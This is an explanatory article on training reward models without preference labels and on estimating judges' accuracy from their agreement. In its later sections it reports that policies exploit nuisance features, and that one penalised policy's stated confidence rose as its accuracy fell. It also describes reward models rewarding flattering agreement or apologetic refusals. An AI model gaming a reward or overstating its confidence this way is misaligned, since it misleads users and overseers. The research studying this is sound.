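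A different sampler breaks the tie. Instead of taking a response from elsewhere, a program can change one fact in the real response. Li and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes two brown horses beside a red fence, where the program changes "red" to "blue". The original is always the chosen caption. In the two-topic model, an edit keeps the topic and turns a correct response into an incorrect one, or an incorrect response into a correct one. Let Δ be the score of the correct version minus that of the incorrect version. Training on these pairs is like fitting the choices of a rater who picks the correct version with probability η, so the loss is again lowest at the log-odds,

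Δ = log(η/(1 − η)),

which is log 4, or about 1.39, when η is 0.8. The corpus may contain many errors as long as the originals are right more often than their edits. At η = 0.5 the margin is zero, and at η = 0.4 it is −0.41, so training would prefer the incorrect versions. The margin also depends only on how reliable the corpus is. A slightly wrong shade and an invented horse would get the same penalty if the originals were equally reliable about both.

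Training only on edits never compares geometry with algebra, so it leaves the difference between the topics undetermined. A sampler that mixes edits with unrelated responses can determine both that difference and the margin between correct and incorrect versions. The size of this margin depends on which comparisons training makes. Li and colleagues consider a case with two possible responses, where 80% of the originals and 20% of the edits are correct. Comparing each original with its own edit gives a margin of log 4. Comparing it with edits of other originals gives log 16, because the correct version is both more common among the originals and less common among the edits. In a batch of eight, where one comparison in eight is between an original and its own edit, the margin is log 11. All three margins rank the correct version higher, but the simple density ratio is the exact optimum only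 when the rejected response is independent of the chosen one.

Real edits don't fit this model exactly. If the fence is white, changing "red" to "blue" replaces one error with another, which does no harm to the ranking of correct captions above incorrect ones. But if a dog could fairly be called either large or small, swapping the words trains the model to reject an accurate caption. A model trained on edited captions might also learn to recognise the edits without checking the picture. Purple motorcycles are rare, so a caption that mentions one may well have been edited by a program that changes colours at random.

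### Training on 11 million tokens of maths pages

Fan and colleagues trained reward models on about 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, which is very little for a language model. Each training set on Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page has about 7,000 rows of 1,536 tokens, or about 10.75 million tokens in total. The researchers started from four pretrained models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones in maths, safety and other subjects.

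The largest average gain was 7.7 points, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that gained 16.1 points on the maths part and finished with an average of 36.2%. Before training, models of this kind with random output layers averaged about 26% over five seeds, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scored 74.7%. Training on web text therefore produced a real improvement but left most of the gap to the model trained on curated data. The strongest of the four models, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 57.0%. Its reward training used no human supervision, although it had already been through instruction tuning, which did.

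The researchers also changed one part of the recipe at a time for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Recipe | Average gain on RewardBench 2 | Gain on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, batches of 32 | 7.7 | 16.1 |
| Batches of 16 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Batches of 8 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| A second, lower-quality maths corpus | 5.3 | 14.2 |
| Splits only at the ends of sentences | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| No centring penalty | 6.4 | 16.9 |

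Each gain is taken from the highest point on its own training curve, so a model's best maths score and best average can come from different points in training. Picking the peak also inflates the gains for all of the recipes.

Batch size does not change the target, because the loss averages over the rejected continuations and so has the same population optimum with seven of them per prefix as with 31. The 6.7-point difference between batches of 8 and 32 therefore means that the trained models are still some way from that optimum, and that their scores reflect the training process as well as the objective.

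Fan and colleagues suggest that splitting text in the middle of a sentence makes the rejected continuations harder to tell from the real one, which forces the model to learn finer distinctions of meaning. It could also make the task easier in one respect, because the real continuation completes the unfinished sentence and most others won't fit grammatically. The alternative procedure also packs sentences into blocks of varying length and adds end markers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of where the text is split.

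### What centring changes

Because the centring penalty grows with the square of every score, it settles the free constant for each prefix by pulling the scores towards zero. It also limits the gaps between them. If the real continuation always wins, the ordinary loss falls forever as the gap d grows. With symmetric scores of d/2 and −d/2, the penalised loss is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.01d²/2,

which is lowest at a gap of about 3.4. Fan and colleagues observed an average gap of around 4 with centring and much larger gaps without it.

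Centring improved best-of-N selection. The researchers drew up to 32 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Choosing answers with the centred reward model raised the best accuracy at any N by 5.2 points according to the paper's text and 5.4 according to its table, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain. Without centring, the gain was 2.8 points. The uncentred model did best with few candidates and did worse than random choice with many. The centred model's accuracy rose with N and then levelled off.

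The free constants can't explain this improvement, because best-of-N compares answers to the same question. The penalty also doesn't reorder the answers at the unrestricted optimum, because for a given prefix, a continuation's penalised score still depends only on its density ratio and increases with it. The benefit must therefore arise away from that optimum, with limited data and a limited network. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that a model should not learn very large scores from noisy comparisons. That is plausible, since best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer and so will pick out any answer whose score is far too high.

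### Training a policy, with an untrained control

Fan and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter reward model in reinforcement learning to train language models on maths problems. Their algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so the free constants don't matter here either. As a control, they repeated the training with rewards from the same Qwen model before it was trained on the web-text comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, at the best of five epochs. MATH is a set of competition problems.

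| Reward model | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained control | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

On MATH, the smaller policy improved by 15.2 points with the trained reward model and by 13.1 with the untrained one, so most of that improvement can't be evidence that the web-text objective found the right target. The trained model beat the untrained one in all four columns, by consistent but small margins of 2.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points. It also came close to the Skywork models and had the best result in the last column, despite its much lower score on RewardBench 2. It is unclear why an untrained reward model helps so much. Its random output layer still takes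 the features of a capable language model as input, and those features may happen to favour complete answers in the expected format.

### How association can raise a benchmark score

A reward model does well on a benchmark if it puts enough pairs in the right order, whatever it bases that order on. Suppose that in 30% of a benchmark's pairs the bad response doesn't address the question, and in the other 70% both responses are relevant but one contains a mistake. A reward model that detects only relevance gets all of the first group right and half of the second, for a total of 65%, which is 15 points above chance. Using this model to choose among relevant answers would be no better than choosing at random.

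Fan and colleagues' best-of-N results suggest that their models learned to recognise more than the topic, because every candidate was an attempt at the same problem. But the models may not have learned to check the mathematics. The candidates were randomly sampled with a limit of 512 tokens, so some probably strayed from the problem or stopped before the end, and a model could reject those by recognising which continuations are coherent.

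Association can also include correctness. The two-topic example rules this out by assuming that correctness is a property of the response and is equally common in every context. In mathematics, whether an answer is correct usually depends on the question. "16 feet" is right for the room with the 56-foot diagonal and wrong for most other rooms, so it should be far more common after that problem than elsewhere, and its pointwise mutual information will be high. The population optimum contains this information unless base rates outweigh it, as they did for the answers 2 and 17. But a model can reject most unrelated continuations without calculating the room's height, so the loss provides little training signal for learning to calculate it.

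The quality of the context can matter too. Suppose two-thirds of pages are careful, with 95% of their statements correct, and the rest are careless, with 50% correct, which makes 80% overall. After a careful prefix, the optimum scores a correct statement higher than an incorrect one by log(0.95/0.05) − log(0.8/0.2) = 1.56. After a careless prefix, the difference is log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.8/0.2) = −1.39, so the incorrect statement scores higher. The objective rewards text that matches its context, including the context's standard of accuracy, so it would help most on clear, well-written prompts and could do harm where the prompt contains mistakes.

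Finally, the reward model starts with features learned from a vast amount of earlier text, and a weak objective may be enough to make its output layer use them. The full recipe raised the safety score by 5.4 points at its peak, although maths pages rarely show anyone refusing a dangerous request. The objective can't have identified safety from such data, so any real improvement must depend on features the model already had. Conversely, Fan and colleagues found that a Skywork model trained on curated preferences also scored real continuations about 4 points above mismatched ones, so training on preference data must at least partly reward fitting the context. When they then trained on curated preferences themselves, RewardBench 2 scores rose by 10.4 points from the web-text model, compared with 6.5 from the plain language model and 13.1 from an instruction-tuned one.

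## How features, penalties and training pairs settle a label-free reward

A reward model can match the density ratio only if it can give any score to any response. Real reward models compute scores from internal features, so they can reward only what those features represent. Li and colleagues studied a very simple case of this restriction. They froze the features of a pretrained model that reads images and text, and trained only a weighted sum of them.

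### One minimum, which need not be the target

The frozen model has a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers. The researchers give it an image, a prompt and a response, take the lists at one chosen layer, and average them over the tokens of the response. If h is this average, the score is

s = w · h,

the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The weights w form the linear head, and training changes nothing else. For the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, the head has 2,048 weights.

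The training pairs are the web captions and edited copies described earlier. Besides changing single words, some edits reorder the sentences and drop a few, or splice in the end of another caption, and a minority of the rejected captions belong to other images. For each comparison, let d be the features of the chosen caption minus those of the rejected one. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the population loss is

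L(w) = E[log(1 + e^(−βw·d))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where β scales the scores, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum or many. If some head ranks every pair correctly, the loss again keeps falling as the scores grow. And if the pairs never differ along some feature direction, the head's weight along that direction has no effect on the loss. The penalty solves both problems because it curves upwards in every direction and the first term never curves downwards, so their sum has exactly one minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point.

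The derivative of log(1 + e^(−z)) is −σ(−z), so setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

w = (β/λ) E[σ(−βw·d) d].

The factor σ(−βw·d) is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. It is close to 1 for a pair that the head badly misorders and close to 0 for a pair that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The solution is therefore proportional to the average difference between chosen and rejected features, with each pair weighted by this probability.

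Suppose there are only two features, which measure how well a caption's colours and counts match the picture. Changing a colour lowers the first by 1, changing a count lowers the second by 1, and β is 1. If 90% of the edits change a colour and λ is 0.1, the colour weight must satisfy w = 9σ(−w), which gives 1.56. The count weight must satisfy w = σ(−w), which gives 0.40. Other edits and penalties give other heads:

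| Head | Edits | λ | Colour weight | Count weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% colour, 10% count | 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| B | 10% colour, 90% count | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| C | 90% colour, 10% count | 0.01 | 3.28 | 1.63 |

All three heads rank every original above its edited copy. But when one caption has a wrong colour and another has three wrong counts, head A scores the second higher, while B and C score the first higher. Each head is the only solution to its own training problem. The mix of edits and the penalty determine how much a wrong colour lowers the score relative to a wrong count, and neither depends on how serious the designers consider each mistake.

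The heads in the experiments don't sit exactly at such a minimum because Li and colleagues trained them with AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the size of the gradient step for each weight but shrinks the weights separately. In a one-weight example with the loss log(1 + e^(−w)) and λ = 1, AdamW stops at w = 0.40 if the adaptive factor multiplying the gradient is 1, and at w = 1.04 if it is 4. The equation still explains why the training pairs should matter, but finding out which reward a trained head has learned requires measurement.

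### The layer and the pairs matter more than the settings

The training pairs need no preference labels, but the researchers did use labels to choose the layer. They chose it by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which has 4,711 pairs of responses with known preferences. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reading the features six layers below the top instead of at the last layer raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the five categories they used for comparing heads. Some of that gain may come from choosing the layer on the same benchmark. But accuracy also rose on VL-RewardBench, which played no part in the choice, from 65.9% to 68.0% overall and from 70.0% to 77.4% on the part that tests for hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the picture. The best layer was between four and 12 below the top in all five models they tried.

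The training settings had almost no effect on the benchmark score. The researchers tried 540 combinations of learning rate, β and penalty strength. Every resulting head ranked at least 99.5% of pairs correctly on data like its training data, and choosing among them changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points. Using four times as many pairs, training for twice as long or changing the order of the pairs changed it by at most 1.4 points. In the example above, changing λ changed the reward, but benchmark accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, so heads with different weights can get the same result.

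Training on different pairs produced different rewards. The researchers used CLIP, a separate model that scores how well text fits an image, to rank the edits by how much each one lowered the caption's score. They trained one head on 15,000 pairs where the score barely changed and another on 15,000 pairs where it fell most.

| Accuracy on | Edits that CLIP missed | Edits that CLIP detected |
|---|---|---|
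| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The heads would seem interchangeable from the first row alone. The gap on the reasoning test is less certain than the gap on hallucination because the reasoning test has only 317 pairs, compared with 749. A repeat with the 4-billion-parameter model gave a similar pattern on hallucination, with 72.1% and 76.5%. How the two sets of edits differ is less clear. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and 43% of the edits came after that point, so the heads may differ partly because one learned mostly from changes late in a caption.

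Whether the features can change also affects which pairs work best. With the model frozen, a linear head trained on 15,000 edited captions reached about 58% accuracy on the five categories, compared with 54.4% for the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. Training the whole model on the curated pairs raised accuracy to 61.3%. The curated pairs evidently contained useful information that a linear head could not extract from the existing features.

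### Nuisance features that the head learns

About two-thirds of the rejected captions are exactly as long as their originals, so those pairs provide no evidence about length. Comparisons between captions of different images do provide such evidence, and the objective doesn't require their length differences to cancel out. Although the pairs were made the same way for both models, the score tended to fall as responses got longer in heads trained on the 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57) and to rise in heads trained on the 8-billion-parameter model (+0.44).

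The safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench mainly measured this effect. The smaller model's head scored 99.8% on it and the larger model's head scored 18.7%. As a result, the smaller model's head led on the full benchmark, 70.8% to 65.9%, although it trailed on the five categories used for comparison, 60.2% to 65.8%. The smaller model's head also scored higher on safety and bias when the training was repeated with eight random seeds, so chance in a single run doesn't explain that ranking.

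A penalty on the weights can create a preference for length even if no training pair differs in length. Suppose the sum of two features measures length, every chosen response is 1 higher on the first feature and 1 lower on the second, and the penalty is twice as heavy on the second weight. The weights are then in the ratio 1 to −½, so a longer response that is higher on both features by the same amount gets a higher score. AdamW's adaptive steps have a similar effect to an uneven penalty.

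The researchers also tried a sampler that did not edit captions. For each image, they labelled a human caption as chosen and a language model's caption as rejected. Human captions may be more accurate, but they also differ from model captions in style and length. The head learned to recognise human writing and scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where both responses come from models and guessing would score 50%. When the researchers instead paired the model's own captions with edited copies, the head scored 68.9%.

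Reward models trained on human preferences learn nuisance features too. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and stock phrases as known examples. The direction of the effect can vary, as it did for the linear heads. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematical problems.

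Preference benchmarks often contain the same cues, so they may not reveal the problem. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict the preferred response in RewardBench 2, the text benchmark that Fan and colleagues used. In the part that tests whether a response stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest predictors were properties such as length and formatting rather than words. In the safety part, the strongest predictor was an apologetic refusal. That cue may be partly legitimate, since it is often right to refuse a dangerous request, but a reward model could still learn to reward the apology without detecting the danger.

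### Choosing among a model's own answers

Best-of-N is a harder test than spotting an edit, because the candidates differ in many ways and most contain no planted mistake. Li and colleagues drew 16 captions per image from two policies, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, on two sets of 500 images. They measured hallucination with CHAIR, here the share of captions that mention an object absent from the picture. The table shows results averaged over the four combinations of policy and image set.

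| Caption chosen by | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|
| The policy's default output, without sampling | 37% |
| Random choice among the 16 | 39% |
| Head trained on edited captions (8B) | 40% |
| Head trained on human against model captions | 42% |
| Head trained on the policy's verified errors | 32% |
| Best possible choice | 8% |

The head trained on edits did no better than chance, even though it had learned to detect edits. When the researchers planted a mistake in a caption, their scorers ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the score difference between the original and the copy was small compared with the differences among the 16 real captions, so it had little effect on which caption ranked first.

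A further test checked whether such heads learn to recognise editing instead of error. When an edit kept the caption true, the 2-billion-parameter head preferred the original 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected if editing alone doesn't affect its preference. The 8-billion-parameter head preferred the original only 29.1% of the time, so it wasn't detecting edits either, but it responded to something besides truth.

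On 500 hard questions about images, the smaller head picked a correct answer from those the larger policy gave 77.6% of the time. The larger head did so 74.0% of the time, although it is better on the five benchmark categories. Taking the most common answer gave 66.8%. Picking the answer to which the untrained 2-billion-parameter model assigned the highest probability gave 76.0%, which is within statistical error of the smaller head's result.

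Given these results, the researchers trained on the policy's own mistakes. They used automatic checks to label its outputs and paired successes with failures on the same prompt. A head trained on 3,462 such pairs lowered hallucination by 5.1 points from the policy's default output (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When they left one image set out of training, the improvement on that set was still 4.1 points. They also used this approach to choose among generated pictures. On 160 difficult prompts, a head trained on verified successes and failures raised the pass rate by 5.4 points over random choice, although the interval ran from 0.5 to 10.3.

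The new captioning head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 67.9% for the edit-trained head. About 70% of its training pairs were questions with right and wrong answers, so the drop partly reflects its training data. The trade-off may be avoidable, because in the 4-billion-parameter model, starting from the edit-trained head and continuing to train on verified pairs gave 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% from edits alone. The captioning results come from the smaller model, so it is still unclear whether one head can do well on both captioning and VL-RewardBench.

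This improvement also came from giving up the label-free setting. The checks compare answers with stored answers, and captions with the objects known to be in the picture, so they use labels for at least part of the target. CHAIR supplied both the training labels for captions and the final measure, so the head may have learned to choose captions that mention fewer of the objects CHAIR looks for. Ruling that out would require a different measure of accuracy. The work is a preprint with one random seed for each selection method, and its intervals reflect variation among prompts but not among training runs. Verified pairs had no clear advantage when the researchers used them to train the policy itself with DPO. The share of captions with hallucinations fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs and to 41.2% with randomly chosen pairs.

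### Conditions for removing a nuisance feature

Instead of changing the pairs, designers can try to remove a nuisance feature before they fit the reward, as in the method of Ng and colleagues described earlier. When somebody has measured the nuisance feature S, their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each prompt and response corresponds to exactly one setting of the hidden factors, so the text contains enough information to recover them.
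- The wanted factors are statistically independent of S. They may still influence the nuisance factors.
- S changes the nuisance factors enough. Any event that depends on them must be more probable at one value of S than at another.

The learner must reproduce the distribution of the text and S while keeping one block of its own factors independent of S. If that block contained any information about the nuisance factors, the probability of some event within it would change with S, so the block would not be independent of S. The block therefore depends only on the wanted factors.

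The learner recovers an invertible transformation of those factors. For example, it might recover accuracy a and clarity c as a + c³ and c. No information is lost, but a reward equal to a is no longer a weighted sum of the recovered factors, so a linear head could not represent it. Ng and colleagues use a small neural network for the reward instead.

The third assumption can never hold exactly when S has two values and a nuisance factor is continuous, because some interval always has equal probability in both groups. The paper nevertheless presents two values as enough. Suppose S is "short" or "long", and verbosity follows a bell curve with variance 1 and an average of 0 for short responses and 1 for long ones. Verbosity then has a 34% chance of lying between 0 and 1 in both groups, which violates the assumption. The violation matters because, if accuracy is unrelated to verbosity, the learner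 could replace accuracy with accuracy + (verbosity − ½)², which has the same distribution in both groups and so passes the independence test despite containing a nuisance factor. More values of S would exclude more of these false solutions.

If nobody has measured the nuisance feature, the guarantee relies instead on people weighting the hidden factors differently, and it needs four conditions. The distribution of the rewards must determine its own parameters, as a bell curve does. The factors must vary in as many independent directions as there are factors, and so must people's weights. People who care about the same factors must also weight them differently enough that no fixed combination of those factors cancels out for a whole group. The learner looks for a solution that fits everyone's rewards with as few nonzero weights and shared factors as the true solution has.

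Suppose one person's reward depends on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5. With enough such variation, the learner can recover factors 3 and 4 as a block, but not separately. Everyone must care about every wanted factor, in addition to the earlier requirement that no nuisance feature influences everyone. If a single labeller ignores accuracy, it is no longer part of the shared block. The theorem also uses people's numerical rewards, whereas preference data normally record only which response they picked.

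Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a measured nuisance feature. In simulations with planted factors and two values of S, the recovered and true factors explained an average of 83% of each other's variance. The researchers attribute the shortfall to limited data and imperfect optimisation, but the ambiguity left by having only two values of S could also contribute.

For a test on text, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers so that agreeing with the user correlated with being correct in the training data, then weakened or reversed that correlation in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 54% for an earlier correction method. In a second test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Their model's worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for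 the ordinary model and 34% for the earlier method.

These are real improvements, but they don't confirm the theorem. If the two kinds of prompt in the first test were equally common, 80% of the answers containing the added phrase were correct, compared with 40% of the others. Correctness was therefore not independent of the phrase, and a learner that followed the theorem exactly would have discarded correctness. The shoe reviews have the same problem, because the topic of a training review reveals whether it is positive. The method may have worked because it separated the factors imperfectly.

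Ng and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the corrected reward, which matters because removing one nuisance feature can make a policy exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with a reward that included a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The penalty therefore caused the damage, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the model pursuing confidence and how much came from its answers being shorter.

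Checking the reward model's scores on a fixed set of responses would not reliably have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another nuisance feature or lowers the true reward, even if the test includes every response's true reward. They prove this by keeping the reward, correction and test set the same and changing only the starting policy, which determines the responses that optimisation finds. They also re-examined a published length correction. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter ones.

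They recommend running best-of-N or training briefly with the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the policy's new responses. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough of these measurements to show that the correction had succeeded.

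## Judges' accuracy estimated from their agreement

The judges that decide whether a policy's responses are correct also make mistakes. Under certain assumptions, we can calculate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose three judges answer the same long list of yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and let Y be the correct answer. The judges have accuracies a, b and c. Their errors are symmetric, meaning that each judge is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, and independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. We can write the first judge's answer as X₁ = E₁Y, where E₁ is +1 if the judge is right and −1 if the judge is wrong. The average of E₁ is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Multiplying the first two judges' answers gives

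X₁X₂ = E₁E₂Y² = E₁E₂,

because Y² is always 1. The unknown answer has dropped out. Since the errors are independent, the average of E₁E₂ is the product of the two averages. Each judge says yes half the time, so the answers have mean 0 and variance 1, and this product is their correlation:

r₁₂ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three pairs of judges give three equations in three unknowns. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the first judge, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves

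(2a − 1)² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃.

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlations are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Then (2a − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so a is either 0.9 or 0.1. All the correlations are positive, so the three accuracies are either all above 0.5 or all below it. The solutions are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which is correct, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which would be correct if every right answer were reversed. The same ambiguity arose in naming two groups of statements. Assuming that the judges beat chance rules out the second solution. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume only that more than half of the judges beat chance.

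Agreement between two judges would not be enough to determine their accuracies. A correlation of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, or from accuracies of about 0.85 each.

### Judges who share their mistakes

Now suppose the third judge copies the second, whose accuracy is 0.7. Their correlation is 1, and each has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with the first judge. For the first judge, the formula gives (2a − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32/1, so the estimated accuracy is 0.66 instead of 0.9. The estimate for each of the other two is 1. A designer who relied on these estimates would follow the second and third judges whenever they disagreed with the first, who is the most accurate.

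Asking more questions would not reveal the error, because two perfect judges and one with an accuracy of 0.66 would produce the same combinations of answers at the same frequencies as these three. Adding a fourth, independent judge would reveal it. If all four judges were independent, r₁₂r₃₄ would equal r₁₄r₂₃. But if the fourth judge has an accuracy of 0.8, the first product is 0.32 × 0.24 ≈ 0.08 and the second is 0.48 × 1 = 0.48.

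But extra judges don't help if they all rely on the same faulty source. Suppose three judges consult a textbook that is right 80% of the time. They report what it says with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their reporting errors are independent.

| Situation | Correlations (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
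| Third judge copies the second | 0.32, 0.32, 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.66, 1, 1 |
| All three use the textbook | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.74, 0.68, 0.62 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |

In the last row, the formula correctly measures how faithfully each judge reports the textbook. If all the judges consult the same book and make errors independently when reporting it, their answers will pass every test of independence, however many judges we add. The correlations identify whatever hidden variable makes the judges' answers independent of one another once we account for it, and we have to assume that this variable is the truth.

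### Dawid and Skene's model

Real judges are often more reliable on one answer than another. A cautious doctor may rarely miss a disease but often diagnose it in healthy people. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated individual error rates from patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model gives every judge a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each response for each correct answer. The model's key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that judges' responses are independent given the correct answer.

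The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm fits the model by alternating two steps. It calculates the probability of each possible answer to each question from the current error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. A majority vote can supply the first guess. Jaffe and colleagues note that EM is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum of the likelihood, so it can fail even where the model identifies the error rates.

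Their own method extends the three-judge calculation. Let b now be the proportion of questions whose answer is yes minus the proportion whose answer is no, and let πᵢ be judge i's balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracies on the two kinds of question. The covariance of judges i and j is

(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1),

which reduces to the earlier formula when b is 0 and errors are symmetric. If b is unknown, it can be found from the joint variation of three judges at once. Three judges can give eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns (two error rates per judge and b). With n questions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When questions have more than two possible answers, Jaffe and colleagues prove that comparing judges in pairs, after reducing the answers to yes/no form, doesn't generally determine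 every entry of the confusion matrices.

Two judges can be enough if the questions come from two groups with different proportions of yes answers and the judges' error rates are the same in both. Each group gives three independent frequencies, which makes six equations for four error rates and two proportions. Hui and Walter introduced this design in 1980 for imperfect medical tests. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses it to check whether a classifier's stated probabilities are right, with examples grouped by score.

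*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) relaxes the independence assumption by dividing the judges into groups whose members share a hidden opinion, which may itself be wrong. This model would describe the copies, but it is not identifiable in general. For example, if a group has only one member, we can't tell from the data whether an error came from the group's hidden opinion or from the member's own slip.

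### Paying for reports that nobody can check

The calculations so far take the judges' answers as given, but people may not bother to form an opinion, or may not report what they think. Peer prediction tries to reward honest effort by comparing one person's report with another's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why paying people for agreeing isn't enough. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. Even after a bad experience, a buyer should think the next buyer has a 0.54 probability of a good one, so someone paid for agreement would report a good experience.

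Their scheme instead uses each report to predict another buyer's report. A report of a bad experience implies a 54% chance that the other buyer reports a good one, and a report of a good experience implies 71%. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the other buyer actually reported. If the other buyer is honest, the unhappy buyer expects

0.54 log 0.54 + 0.46 log 0.46 = −0.69

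for the truth, and

0.54 log 0.71 + 0.46 log 0.29 = −0.75

for the lie. Adding a constant can make the payments positive. The organiser must know all of these probabilities, the buyers must share them, and buyers' experiences must be independent given the product's quality.

Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. Another equilibrium is for all buyers to always report a good experience. It is uninformative, because the reports don't depend on the experiences, yet each buyer receives log 0.71 = −0.34, more than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that this problem is unavoidable when two people answer one yes/no question and report only their answers.

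*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 30% of people answer "yes" and the average prediction was 20%, "yes" earns a high score even though it is a minority view. Someone who holds an opinion has a reason to think it is more common than others realise, and so expects to score best by stating it.

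Another way is to ask each judge several questions. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scheme for yes/no answers in which making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium. It pays two judges one unit if they agree on the same question and subtracts one unit if their answers to two different questions agree. Judges with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 agree on 74% of shared questions and, if half the answers are yes, on 50% of mismatched ones. Their expected payment is therefore 0.24, which is half the correlation between their answers. If both always say yes, they agree on all shared and mismatched questions, so they earn nothing.

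The scheme needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that a person who sees an ape in a picture becomes more likely to expect someone else to say "monkey", so two people would earn more by calling both animals apes. Related answers were common in their data from 104 peer-graded questions in online courses. The condition that makes it safe to extend the scheme unchanged beyond two answers held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. They propose paying for any pair of answers that tend to occur together, so that "ape" and "monkey" count as agreeing.

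| Scheme | What people report | Main assumptions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | One answer | Everyone, including the organiser, knows the same probabilities | Giving a fixed answer can pay more than honesty |
| Prelec | An answer and a prediction | Many respondents with shared prior beliefs, which the organiser need not know | If everyone swaps the answers' meanings, the payments stay the same |
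| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Several yes/no answers | Similar, independent questions; honest answers are positively correlated | Swapping yes and no pays the same |
| Shnayder and colleagues | Several answers with any number of options | As above, but the organiser knows or learns which answers tend to occur together | Swapping or merging answers can pay the same |

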